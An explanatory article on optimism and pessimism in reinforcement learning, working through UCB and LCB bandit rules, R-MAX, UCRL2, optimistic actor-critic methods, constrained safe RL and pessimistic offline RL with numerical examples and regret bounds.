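# Optimism for Learning and Pessimism for Safety in Reinforcement Learning Agents

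## What optimism and pessimism mean for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by acting. The agent takes an action, observes what happens, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. It isn't told what the other actions would have brought, so it needs a rule for handling options it knows little about. Optimism, or "optimism in the face of uncertainty", means choosing as if each uncertain option were as good as the evidence allows, while pessimism means choosing as if each were as bad as the evidence allows. Researchers conventionally use optimism for agents that learn while they act, and pessimism for agents that learn from a fixed record of past decisions or have to respect safety limits, as *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi,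 Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) notes.

### Bandits and regret

The simplest setting for both rules is the multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, once called one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay differently. There are K options (the "arms") and T rounds. In each round the agent picks one option and sees a reward, here a number between 0 and 1, for that option alone. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives examples such as a news site choosing which headline to show each visitor and a doctor choosing a drug for each successive patient. Medical trials were the original application, and the difficulty there is that the doctor sees how a patient responds to the chosen drug but never how that patient would have responded to another.

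Each option a has a true mean reward μ(a), which the agent does not know. Write μ* for the highest of these means. The regret after T rounds is the reward lost by comparison with playing the best option every time:

R(T) = T·μ* − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the options the agent picked. The agent cannot compute its own regret, because it does not know μ*. Regret is a yardstick for the people who analyse the agent. They usually ask for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. The benchmark need not be the best option, either. An analyst can also measure regret against the policy that was in use before the agent arrived, and the choice of benchmark turns out to matter a good deal when comparing optimism with pessimism.

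A "greedy" agent, which tries every option once and then always picks the one with the best average so far, can get stuck on a worse option. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example with two options. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. With probability 1/4, the single trial of the second option gives 0, and the agent then chooses the first option in every later round. This loses an average of 1/4 per round compared with choosing the second option, or about 250 over a thousand rounds.

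### Confidence intervals and the two rules

The greedy agent fails because it trusts an average from one trial as much as an average from a thousand. A confidence interval corrects for that. It is the range of values for an unknown quantity that the data so far do not rule out at a stated error rate. After n independent trials of an option, its interval runs from the observed mean minus w to the observed mean plus w, where

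w = √( log(K/δ) / (2n) )

with the natural logarithm and δ as the error rate. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from the truth: the chance that the observed mean falls short of the true mean by w or more is at most exp(−2nw²). Set that equal to δ/K, solve for w, and the chance that any of the K upper ends lies below its true mean is at most δ. The same holds for the lower ends. Other texts use somewhat larger constants, but the interval always narrows in proportion to 1/√n, so four times the data halves it.

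The two rules follow at once:

- UCB (upper confidence bound) picks the option with the highest value of mean + w.
- LCB (lower confidence bound) picks the option with the highest value of mean − w.

*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) compares the two rules using this width. To see how much they can differ, suppose an agent has tried option A 100 times, with a mean reward of 0.60, and option B only 4 times, with a mean of 0.55. The rewards are graded scores between 0 and 1, K is 2 and δ is 0.05.

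| Option | Trials | Mean | Half-width w | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.136 | 0.464 | 0.736 |
| B | 4 | 0.55 | 0.679 | −0.129 | 1.229 |

UCB picks B because B's upper bound of 1.229 is higher than A's 0.736. LCB picks A because A's lower bound of 0.464 is higher than B's, which is below zero. Mean rewards must lie between 0 and 1, but trimming B's interval to that range would change neither choice. B's interval covers that whole range, so at this error rate, its four trials have not ruled out any possible mean reward.

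Suppose A's true mean is 0.60. If B's is 0.70, playing A for a hundred rounds gives a regret of 10. If B's is 0.40, playing B for a hundred rounds gives a regret of 20. The data are consistent with both values of B's mean. An agent running UCB keeps trying B until B's interval is narrow enough to show whether B is better. An agent running LCB stays with A as long as A's average reward stays about the same, so it collects no more evidence on B.

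The error rate of 5 per cent covers only a single look at the data. A learning agent looks after every round and uses what it sees to decide what to sample next. Sentenac and colleagues show that the chance of some upper end falling below its true mean at any time in T rounds is at most Tδ. For δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing. The usual remedy is to make δ smaller as the horizon grows, for instance 1/T². For a thousand rounds, the half-widths in the example roughly double, to 0.269 and 1.347, and both rules still choose as before. The widening is modest because δ enters only through a logarithm.

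### What more data can settle

A confidence interval describes uncertainty about an option's mean, not about the outcome of the next trial. After a million tosses of a fair coin, the interval for the mean is very narrow, but the next toss is as unpredictable as the first. Uncertainty from chance is called *aleatoric*, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called *epistemic*. On the common account, more data reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Optimism and pessimism adjust only for epistemic uncertainty, so an option that is noisy but well measured gets almost no bonus from UCB and almost no penalty from LCB.

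That account is a little too simple. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities each. For example, "aleatoric" has meant both the noise in the data-generating process and the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data. These can differ because a model's beliefs may not match the world.

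A second complication matters more for an agent that chooses its own data. Whether data can reduce an uncertainty depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a problem with two regions. All the training data come from the first region, where every label is a fair coin toss. A hidden bit fixes the label in the second region but has no influence on the first. However much data arrive from the first region, one bit of uncertainty remains about the label in the second, and a single observation there removes it. Similarly, in the bandit, a million further trials of A leave B's half-width at 0.679. Young also shows that when only a small share of the observations comes from the second region, the number needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. An agent that tries B one round in a thousand therefore needs about a thousand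 times as many rounds to learn about B as one that tries it every round.

Counting trials works for two options but not for a robot with a camera, which never sees quite the same image twice. In such cases, engineers often train several neural networks on the same task and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Young proves that under some kinds of training this disagreement shrinks to zero even though the real uncertainty has not changed. An optimistic agent then loses its reason to try the unknown option, and a pessimistic agent loses its reason to avoid it.

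### States, actions and policies

In a bandit, a choice affects only the reward of that round. In most tasks, choices also affect later rewards, and the standard model for these tasks is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions, a probability distribution over next states for each state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The value of a policy is the expected total reward from following it, often over an episode of H steps. Foster and Rakhlin point out that a bandit is the special case with one state and one step. Regret is defined as in a bandit, but with policies in place of options. It is the sum over episodes of the difference between the value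 of the best policy and the value of the policy the agent used.

UCB and LCB carry over as well, once one thinks of whole environments in place of single options. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the general recipe for optimism: collect every environment that is consistent with the data, find the most favourable one, and act as if it were real. Pessimism swaps in the least favourable. With C for the set of consistent environments and V(π, M) for the value of policy π in environment M, the two rules are

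- optimism: choose π to maximize the *largest* V(π, M) over all M in C;
- pessimism: choose π to maximize the *smallest* V(π, M) over all M in C.

A bandit environment amounts to a list of mean rewards, so the two lines reduce to UCB and LCB.

### Safety limits, violations and traps

Reward alone is an awkward way to express safety, because enough reward elsewhere can outweigh any harm. The usual fix is to keep a second account. In a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent solves

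maximize expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is a limit that the designer sets. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as one of the most popular formulations, and *SGPC* (2026), a recent method for safe reinforcement learning, still starts from it. In *Safety Modulation* (2025) the cost is 1 whenever a safety violation occurs, so that the total cost counts violations and d is the number the designer will tolerate.

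That formula limits only the expected cost, so a policy can meet the constraint and still be unsafe in some episodes. Suppose the limit is d = 1 and a policy incurs no cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the remaining one. Its expected cost is exactly 1, which meets the constraint, but one episode in a hundred is a safety violation, meaning an episode or step in which the cost exceeds its limit or the agent reaches a forbidden state. Wachi, Shen and Sui's survey includes stricter versions, such as constraints that must hold at every step and constraints that must hold with probability 1. A limit on the expected cost can still help prevent rare disasters if the designer sets it tightly. The chance of entering an unsafe state at least once can never exceed the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so limiting the expected number of visits to 0.01 also limits that chance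 to 1 per cent.

Checking the safety of each action separately can fail to prevent an accident, because actions that each pass the check can still lead to a state with no safe action. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto give the example of a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall, where even a Formula 1 driver could not avoid a crash. They therefore require that, with high probability, all the remaining steps of the episode be safe too.

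Some mistakes are worse than a violation because nothing the agent does afterwards can repair them. A trap is a state, or group of states, that the agent can enter but never leave. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general learning agents, adds that the reward inside is very low, which is why traps matter. Violations and traps overlap, but a speeding car can slow down again, and a warehouse robot that drives into a dead end may be stuck without breaking any rule. Standard theory often excludes traps by assuming ergodicity, meaning that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. Wachi and colleagues note in their survey that this assumption fails in many applications because an agent cannot recover by itself from a catastrophic action.

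Regret becomes a misleading measure of performance when an environment contains traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) reports as well known that agents built for sublinear regret in ergodic environments fall into traps wherever traps exist. Some measures of success don't penalize this. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that a policy that enters a trap can still score well if the analysis resets the agent to its starting state after each episode or computes regret from the agent's current state. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds the same flaw in asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent to eventually do as well as possible from its current position. An agent in a trap meets this requirement whatever it does, because all actions there are equally bad and therefore all optimal.

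### Where the two rules collide

UCB and LCB compute the same interval from the same data, but UCB acts on the upper end and LCB on the lower. This difference matters because the informative options are often also the risky ones. In the example, one more trial of B would narrow its half-width by about 0.072, while one more trial of A would narrow A's by less than 0.001. The reduction for B is roughly a hundred times as large because the agent has hardly tried it, which is also why nobody knows what harm it might do.

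Adding a cost shows how optimism and pessimism can conflict. Suppose 2 of the 100 trials of A caused harm, none of the 4 trials of B did, and the designer wants the chance of harm per trial to stay under 0.2. Being pessimistic about a cost means using the upper end of its interval. With the same half-widths, the upper end is 0.156 for A, which meets the limit, and 0.679 for B, which doesn't, even though B has caused no harm so far. B would need 47 harmless trials in total before its upper end fell below 0.2, but an agent that keeps to the limit isn't allowed to run the other 43. The agent's optimism about reward favors B, but its pessimism about harm prevents it from collecting the data that might show B is safe.

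Researchers have proposed several ways to live with this:

- Use optimism throughout, on the ground that exploring is the only way to find the best option and that a bad trial costs little.
- Use pessimism throughout when the data are fixed or when a mistake would be permanent.
- Split the objective, with optimism about reward and pessimism about cost. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) departs from this split in order to cure over-timid exploration: while exploring, its agent uses a favourable estimate of the cost as well.
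- Let the learner explore and put the caution in a separate component, such as a shield that blocks unsafe actions or a backup policy that takes over. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) hands control to a trusted policy before the worst-case cost can exceed the budget, and confines optimistic planning to simulations.
- Ask a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can act in the agent's place, as in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*.
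- Doubt the cautious answers themselves, because a pessimistic agent may never discover that it was wrong about B, and because a guarantee that held when the designer issued it may lapse as the environment changes.

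## The case for optimism: trying what might be good

Optimism is useful because an agent can correct its overestimates by acting on them. An agent that overrates an option picks it, sees the result and lowers its estimate. If it underrates the option instead, it avoids it and gets no result that would raise the estimate, so the error may last as long as the agent runs. When a highly rated option is as good as the agent estimated, the agent loses nothing by trying it.

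The two options from the previous section show how large the difference can be. UCB picks the barely tried option B over option A, which has a mean of 0.60 and an upper confidence bound of 0.736. Suppose this is a mistake because B's true mean is 0.4 and, for simplicity, that every new try of B gives a reward of exactly 0.4.

| Further tries of B | B's mean | Half-width | B's upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
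| 0 | 0.550 | 0.679 | 1.229 |
| 4 | 0.475 | 0.480 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0.450 | 0.392 | 0.842 |
| 15 | 0.432 | 0.312 | 0.743 |
| 16 | 0.430 | 0.304 | 0.734 |

After 16 tries, B's upper end is below A's, and the agent goes back to A. Each try of B gave 0.2 less reward than A would have, so the agent lost 3.2 in total.

The agent will return to B occasionally, because A's interval also narrows with more trials. But A's upper end never drops below 0.60 if its average holds, and B's does so once B has 52 trials. At this error rate the agent can therefore try B at most 48 more times, for a total loss of 9.6, whether it runs for a thousand rounds or a million. Now suppose B's true mean is 0.7. The optimist then loses 0.1 each time it tries A, and a similar calculation allows at most 85 more of these tries, for a total loss of 8.5. An LCB agent loses nothing if B is worse than A, but if B's mean is 0.7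 it loses 0.1 in every round, or 100 after a thousand rounds and 1,000 after ten thousand.

### The regret bound for UCB

The example assumed tidy rewards. The general argument needs only that the confidence intervals hold, meaning that each contains its option's true mean in every round. Write Δ for an option's gap, the difference between the best mean μ* and the option's own mean μ(a). Suppose UCB picks an option a with gap Δ after n earlier trials of it. Then:

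- a's upper end is at least as high as the best option's, or UCB would have picked the best option.
- The best option's upper end is at least μ*, because its interval holds.
- a's upper end is at most μ(a) + 2w. The observed mean exceeds the true one by at most w, and UCB adds another w.

Chaining these gives μ(a) + 2w ≥ μ*, which is the same as 2w ≥ Δ. With the formula for w from the previous section, this becomes

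n ≤ 2·log(K/δ) / Δ²

Once option a has had more tries than that, the agent cannot pick it again unless an interval has failed. Setting δ = 1/T² keeps the chance of any failure over T rounds to at most 2/T. A failure can add at most T to the regret, so failures add no more than 2 to the expected regret. The same choice turns log(K/δ) into log K + 2·log T, so the number of tries is on the order of log(T)/Δ². Each try adds Δ to the regret, so the regret from option a is on the order of log(T)/Δ. This is a strong result because log T grows slowly. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles it, and so roughly doubles the number of wasted tries.

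Very little in the argument is specific to averages of independent rewards. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reduces it to one statistical condition, that the intervals hold with high probability and shrink as the agent repeats an option, and the rest is arithmetic. The same short proof covers rules that use the observed variance and rules that share information between options through a linear model or a Gaussian process (a statistical model of an unknown function), as long as there are finitely many options. It doesn't cover rewards that an adversary chooses.

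Even when Δ is tiny and the bound log(T)/Δ becomes huge, regret stays limited because picking an option that is worse by Δ adds at most TΔ over T rounds. Regret is greatest for gaps near √(log(T)/T), which are too small to detect quickly but large enough to matter. Even then, the total regret over K options grows only as √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, and Foster and Rakhlin note that no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

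Even in bandit problems, an optimistic algorithm can explore the wrong options when trying one option gives information about others. UCB picks an option only if it might be the best. Suppose a third option gives a known reward of 0.1 and also reveals whether A or B is better. Trying it once could save dozens of tries of B, but UCB will never try it.

The argument also depends on a single try doing little harm. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so one bad choice can lose at most 1, and the next round offers the same options. In a Markov decision process, one bad choice can lose more than that and change which options are available later.

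### R-MAX: treating the unknown as the best possible

An agent that moves between states can't simply pick an unfamiliar action, because the state where that action is available may be many steps away. It needs a reason to make the journey. R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, introduced, supplies that reason by planning in a partly fictitious world. Optimistic starting values were by then a familiar trick in reinforcement learning, and Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted to prove why the trick works. Their algorithm runs as follows:

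1. Mark every pair of a state and an action as unknown. In the agent's model, every unknown pair leads with certainty to an imaginary state that pays the maximum reward, Rmax, forever.
2. Compute the policy that is best in this model over the next T steps, where T is the time a good policy needs to show its long-run average reward. Follow the policy in the real world.
3. Record the reward and the next state after each action.
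4. When a pair has had enough visits, mark it as known and replace the imaginary outcome with the observed frequencies. Then plan again.

The agent always follows the best plan in its model, so it never decides whether to explore or exploit. It tries unknown state-action pairs because the model assigns them the highest possible value.

The proof relies on what Brafman and Tennenholtz call the "implicit explore or exploit" lemma. The model is accurate about known pairs and overestimates the rest, so the plan's value in the model is at least the best value achievable in reality. The model and reality differ only along paths that reach an unknown pair. If the agent is unlikely to reach one in the next T steps, its real reward is therefore close to the best. Otherwise, it is likely to learn something new. More precisely, for any margin α, either the average reward is within α of the best or the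 chance of reaching an unknown pair is at least α/Rmax. With rewards up to 1 and a margin of 0.1, the second case means a chance of at least 10 per cent in each stretch of T steps.

Learning can't go on forever, because there are finitely many pairs and each needs a fixed number of visits. Brafman and Tennenholtz conclude that R-MAX gets close to the best average reward, with high probability, in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, T and the required precision. A polynomial bound can still be very large. With ten states, T of ten steps, rewards up to 1 and a precision of 0.1, their formula requires 64 billion visits to a pair before it counts as known. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows, and its visit count is not a practical setting.

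### UCRL2: planning in the most favourable plausible world

R-MAX treats each pair as either wholly unknown or known, and throws away whatever it learned from the first visits until the threshold is met. UCRL2, from Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, uses confidence intervals instead, and so comes closer to UCB. It works in episodes of varying length. At the start of each one the agent

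1. estimates the mean reward and the next-state probabilities of every pair from its records;
2. puts an interval around each estimate, with a width proportional to 1/√n after n visits, and collects all the environments that fit inside the intervals;
3. finds the environment in that collection with the highest achievable average reward, along with the policy that achieves it;
4. follows that policy until it has used some pair as often in this episode as in all earlier episodes together.

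The agent can find the most favourable environment with a simple rule. For each state-action pair, it shifts as much probability as the interval allows from the least valuable next state to the most valuable. If the records give an action equal chances of leading to a good state or a bad one, and the interval allows the two probabilities to change by a total of 0.4, the agent plans as if they were 0.7 and 0.3.

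The stopping rule keeps the agent on one plan long enough to carry it out. With ten states and two actions, the agent changes its policy at most 372 times in a million steps.

Jaksch and colleagues measure regret against the best long-run average reward. To state the bound they introduce the diameter D of an environment. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from one to the other fastest; D is the average number of steps for the hardest such trip. With S states and A actions, the regret after T steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

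34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ))

The reasoning is similar to that for UCB. The predicted reward in the chosen environment is at least as high as the best the agent could earn in the real one, so the agent's loss is at most the gap between the predicted reward and the reward it receives. That gap comes from errors within the confidence intervals, which shrink with every visit. Unlike the bound for UCB, this one includes a factor of D, because an error about where an action leads can lose the agent more than one step's reward. The agent may land in a poor region and have to walk back, but since it can reach any state in about D steps, it loses at most about D in reward by being in the wrong place.

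Jaksch and colleagues also prove that every algorithm must, in some environment, have a regret of at least 0.015·√(DSAT). Their own upper bound is larger by a factor of √(DS), apart from constants and logarithms. Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, closed that gap up to logarithmic factors with UCRL-V, an optimistic algorithm whose intervals also use the observed variance. So optimism is close to the best possible strategy in these environments too, at least in how fast regret grows. The constants remain very large, however. For ten states, two actions and a diameter of ten, the UCRL2 bound guarantees an average loss below 0.1 per step only after about 130 billion steps.

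### The assumption that there is a way back

Both results need the agent to be able to reach every state again. UCRL2 makes this explicit by assuming a finite diameter D, which only requires that some policy lead back to each state. Jaksch and colleagues argue that a finite diameter seems necessary for any interesting regret bound, because exploring a poor action may take the agent into a bad part of the environment. If even one state is a trap, D is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

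The assumption that there are no traps is easier to miss in R-MAX. Brafman and Tennenholtz don't formally exclude traps, but they judge a policy by what it earns from the worst starting state. In an environment with a trap, that state is inside the trap, so the standard drops to the reward available there, and an agent that falls in still meets it. They defend this choice with the example of a state where one action is right and any other leads to a state of very low value. An agent without prior knowledge can't tell which action is right until it has tried the others, so no learner could guarantee choosing correctly the first time. They say their results are mainly of interest where every state is reachable from every other.

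This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it also limits the argument for optimism. An agent can correct itself only if it can still use what it learns from a mistake. The case for pessimism begins with environments where an irreversible mistake prevents this.

### Optimism with neural networks

Tables of counts work for ten states, but for a simulated robot with continuous joint angles, engineers commonly use an actor-critic method. One neural network, the actor, chooses actions. Another, the critic, estimates the total future reward an action will lead to, learning partly from its own estimates of later steps.

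Critics of this kind are too optimistic by accident. Suppose ten actions are all worth 5 and the critic's estimates range from 4 to 6. The highest estimate will be close to 6, and the critic then uses this inflated value to update its estimates for earlier steps. Unlike UCB's bonus, this overestimate has no fixed relation to how little data the agent has, so it doesn't reliably shrink with experience or steer the agent toward actions it knows little about.

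*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) proposed a remedy that became standard, TD3, which trains two critics and learns from the lower of their two estimates. If the critics estimate 10 and 14, the agent uses 10. This is the mean, 12, minus half the difference, 2, so it has the form of LCB, with the critics' disagreement in place of the half-width. Adding the 2 instead gives an optimistic estimate of 14. Later methods multiply the disagreement by a number β, so that negative values of β make the agent pessimistic and positive values make it optimistic.

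Pessimistic estimates corrected the inflated values, but they also made agents explore less. In *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) trained an optimistic and a pessimistic version of the same agent on two simulated robots. The optimistic version did better on HalfCheetah, a running task, and the pessimistic version did better on Hopper, a one-legged robot. They therefore used a bandit algorithm to choose between pessimism (β = −1) and optimism (β = 0) at the start of each episode. The algorithm judges each choice by the improvement in reward over the previous episode. The optimistic setting is mild, since it averages the critics' estimates. Moskovitz and colleagues count this as optimism because the average tends to be too high.

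They ran the method on seven simulated control tasks, with a million steps and ten random seeds for each. It beat TD3 by a statistically significant margin on six. The full method also had critics that predict a whole distribution of future rewards in place of one number, so the comparison needs the versions in between:

| Average reward | TD3 | TD3 with distributional critics | TD3 with the bandit | Both |
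|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 11,170 | 12,477 | 13,144 |
| Ant | 4,242 | 5,642 | 6,096 | 6,336 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 3,392 | 3,458 | 3,688 |
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,003 | 5,445 | 5,899 |

The bandit alone accounts for most of the gain on HalfCheetah and Ant, but very little on Hopper and Humanoid. The preferred degree of optimism also changed during training. On Ant, the agent grew more pessimistic for about half the run and then more optimistic, which no fixed setting could do.

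In *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, Nauman and Cygan (2025) use one actor for optimism and another for pessimism. The optimistic actor, guided by the upper estimate, collects the data. The pessimistic actor, guided by the lower estimate, supplies the values the critics learn from, and its policy is the one they evaluate. A penalty keeps the actors from drifting too far apart, since the pessimistic actor would otherwise have to learn from situations it would never reach itself. The method adjusts its degree of optimism to keep the two a set distance apart.

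They tested it on 30 walking and manipulation tasks, again with a million steps and ten seeds, against five other methods, including TD3 and the bandit method of Moskovitz and colleagues. All used the same network designs. The two-actor method reached the best competitor's final score in 60 per cent of the steps and used about 15 per cent more computing time than a standard one-actor method.

Their ablations, which removed one part at a time, are more informative about optimism itself. On 15 tasks with half a million steps, an agent with only the optimistic actor scored 0.08 of the full method's result, and 0.17 with eight times as many learning updates per step. Without the penalty that ties the actors together, the corresponding scores were 0.42 and 0.77. These results are good evidence for using optimism to decide where to look while staying cautious about the value of what the agent finds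 there, but poor evidence for optimism throughout. *DROP* (Kobayashi, 2024) combines optimism and pessimism differently, with a set of critics spread evenly from pessimistic to optimistic and an actor that learns from the middle of the range. It performed about as well as the leading methods on its benchmarks.

None of these experiments tests the assumption behind R-MAX and UCRL2, because the simulator guarantees it. When Hopper falls over, the episode ends and the simulator stands it up again, so the robot loses only the reward it would have earned in the rest of that episode. The results include average rewards and success rates but no count of falls or collisions during training. In Nauman and Cygan's tests, the final score measures only the pessimistic actor, so what the optimistic actor did during a million steps of data collection affects the score only through what the pessimistic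 actor learned from it. The gains are real for agents that can fail without lasting damage, but the results don't show how many failures the learning took or what the same exploration would do to a robot that breaks when it falls.

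## The case for pessimism when the data are fixed

Optimism works because an agent that overrates an option tries it and discovers the error. A hospital learning a treatment policy from ten years of patient records can't do that. If its analysis overrates a drug, no new data arrive to correct the error before the policy goes into use. In this setting, called offline reinforcement learning ("batch" in older work), the agent chooses a policy from a dataset that someone else collected and gathers no more data. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives the examples of medicine and self-driving cars, where records are plentiful but trial and error is costly and risky. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), optimism is counterproductive here because it produces policies that confidently choose actions the data hardly support.

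### Why the best-looking option disappoints

The greedy agent described earlier abandoned the better of two options after one unlucky trial. A lucky trial does as much damage when the data are fixed. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where the best option always pays 1/2 and every other option pays 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the dataset holds thousands of trials of the best option and one trial of each of ten others. The chance that at least one of the ten paid 1 is 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, or 94 per cent. In that case, a greedy rule picks an option that paid 1, predicts a reward of 1 per round and gets 1/4 on average.

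More data of the same kind may not help. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset size of 500 records or more, there is a problem in which the greedy rule loses almost 0.3 on average, even though over 90 per cent of the records come from the best option.

Each average in this example is an unbiased estimate, but picking the largest introduces bias, because an option is more likely to be picked when its average is too high. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and Jin and colleagues call it a spurious correlation between the policy and the errors in its data. They show that the greedy rule's loss is at most the overestimate of the option it picks plus the underestimate of the best option. The best option does not depend on the data, so the error in its estimate averages to zero, but the error in the picked option's estimate does not.

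If ten options are all worth 0 and each trial has noise of standard deviation 1, the highest of the ten averages is typically about 1.5 after one trial each and about 0.15 after a hundred trials each. When the numbers of trials are unequal, the rarely tried options produce most of the extreme averages, so one of them tends to have the highest average.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, point out that overestimating a single bad policy is enough to lead to a bad choice, whereas underestimates matter only if they affect every good policy. A greedy rule therefore needs informative data on every policy, and even ten states with two actions each allow 1,024 deterministic policies. Buckman and colleagues argue that realistic tasks are close to the worst case, because most policies are bad and most are poorly measured, so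 some bad policy is likely to look excellent.

### What subtracting the width guarantees

LCB counteracts this bias by subtracting the half-width w from each average before comparing them. The proof mirrors the one for UCB. Suppose all the confidence intervals hold, and compare LCB's pick with any option a:

- The pick's true mean is at least its lower end.
- The pick's lower end is at least a's lower end, or LCB would have picked a.
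- The lower end of a is at least μ(a) − 2w(a).

LCB therefore loses at most 2w(a) compared with a. By the earlier proof, UCB loses at most twice the half-width of the option that *UCB picked*. That half-width shrinks with each pick if the agent keeps learning, but it stays the same when the data are fixed.

In the running example, UCB picks option B, which has barely been tried, so the bound on its loss against A is 1.358. That bound guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. LCB picks A, and it would lose at most 0.27 against a third option with 100 trials, the same number as A. LCB also has no useful guarantee against B.

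Rashidinejad and colleagues express this in terms of coverage. Let C be one divided by an option's share of the dataset, so that C is 2 for an option that makes up half the records and 100 for one that makes up a hundredth. With N records, K options and probability at least 1 − 2δ, LCB's loss against that option is at most

2·√( C·log(2K/δ) / N )

provided N is large enough relative to C. For ten options, 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.07 against an option with half the records and 0.49 against one with a hundredth. It makes no difference how the remaining records are spread over the other options. The comparison option need not be the best one, so LCB does nearly as well as *any* option that the data cover well.

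If the best option makes up more than half the records, copying the most frequent choice is better than LCB, because its expected loss shrinks exponentially with N while LCB's bound shrinks only as 1/√N. Copying fails completely when the best option is a minority choice. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of LCB's penalty achieves the best rate in both situations. Surprisingly, this difficulty disappears in the slightly harder problem where the agent must choose in at least two different contexts, such as for two types of patient. LCB is then optimal at every level of coverage, up to logarithmic factors.

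### The guarantee over many steps

Jin and colleagues extend the idea to Markov decision processes with an algorithm that plans backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step, for every state and action, it

1. estimates the reward plus the value of the next state from the records;
2. subtracts a penalty Γ, large enough to cover the estimate's error with high probability;
3. trims the result to the range of possible values;
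4. picks the action with the highest result and passes its value back to the previous step.

The penalty is the exploration bonus from optimistic algorithms with its sign flipped. If the penalties do cover the errors, the loss against the best policy is at most

2 · (expected sum of Γ over the steps *the best policy* would take)

The bound depends only on the penalties along the best policy's path, even though the algorithm doesn't know that policy. In a small deterministic environment, each penalty shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of records of that step. Quadrupling the records of every step on the best path therefore roughly halves the bound, while adding records elsewhere doesn't change it. Jin and colleagues also prove that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no algorithm can improve on this guarantee by more than logarithmic factors and factors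 that depend on the number of features and the length of the episode.

This allows a learned policy to outperform the people who produced the data. Even if doctors often prescribed a poor drug, the policy can learn to prefer the good one if they also prescribed it often enough. Buckman and colleagues compare pessimism with imitation learning, which copies the behaviour in the records. When many random actions are added to a few expert demonstrations, the imitator performs badly, while a pessimistic algorithm with a suitable penalty performs about as well as before.

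With neural networks there are no counts to compute Γ from, so engineers use substitutes. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes conservative Q-learning, one of the strongest offline methods, which adds a term to the critic's training that pushes its estimates down. Many other methods penalize the policy for departing from the behaviour in the data. Buckman and colleagues show that this penalty is a cruder form of pessimism and may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

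Large state spaces also bring problems that pessimism doesn't solve. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) restates a classic result that a standard way of estimating a policy's value can diverge even with infinite data and a model class that contains the right answer.

### The worst-case tie

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, challenge the idea that any of this makes pessimism optimal. They study the bandit with fixed data and consider every rule that picks the option with the highest value of

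mean + α/√n

where n is the option's number of trials. A positive α gives UCB, a negative α gives LCB and zero gives the greedy rule. For any α between the usual LCB and UCB settings, the worst-case loss is at most a constant times √(log(K/δ)/n_min), where n_min is the number of trials of the least-tried option. They also prove that no rule of any kind can have a worst-case loss below a constant times 1/√n_min. By this standard UCB, LCB and the greedy rule are all optimal up to logarithmic factors.

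In the running example, four trials of B are too few to tell whether B is much better or much worse than A. Any rule has to pick A or B, and in some possible world that pick is wrong by roughly 1/√4. How the rule handles uncertainty determines which world is its worst, but has little effect on how bad that world is.

Online bandit theory can judge rules by how close they come to the best possible result on each problem separately, but Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can meet this standard with fixed data. A rule that leans towards A almost never errs in worlds where A is better, so it sets a very demanding benchmark there, as does a rule that leans towards B where B is better. No single rule can match both benchmarks, and the ratio by which it falls short grows without limit as the data increase.

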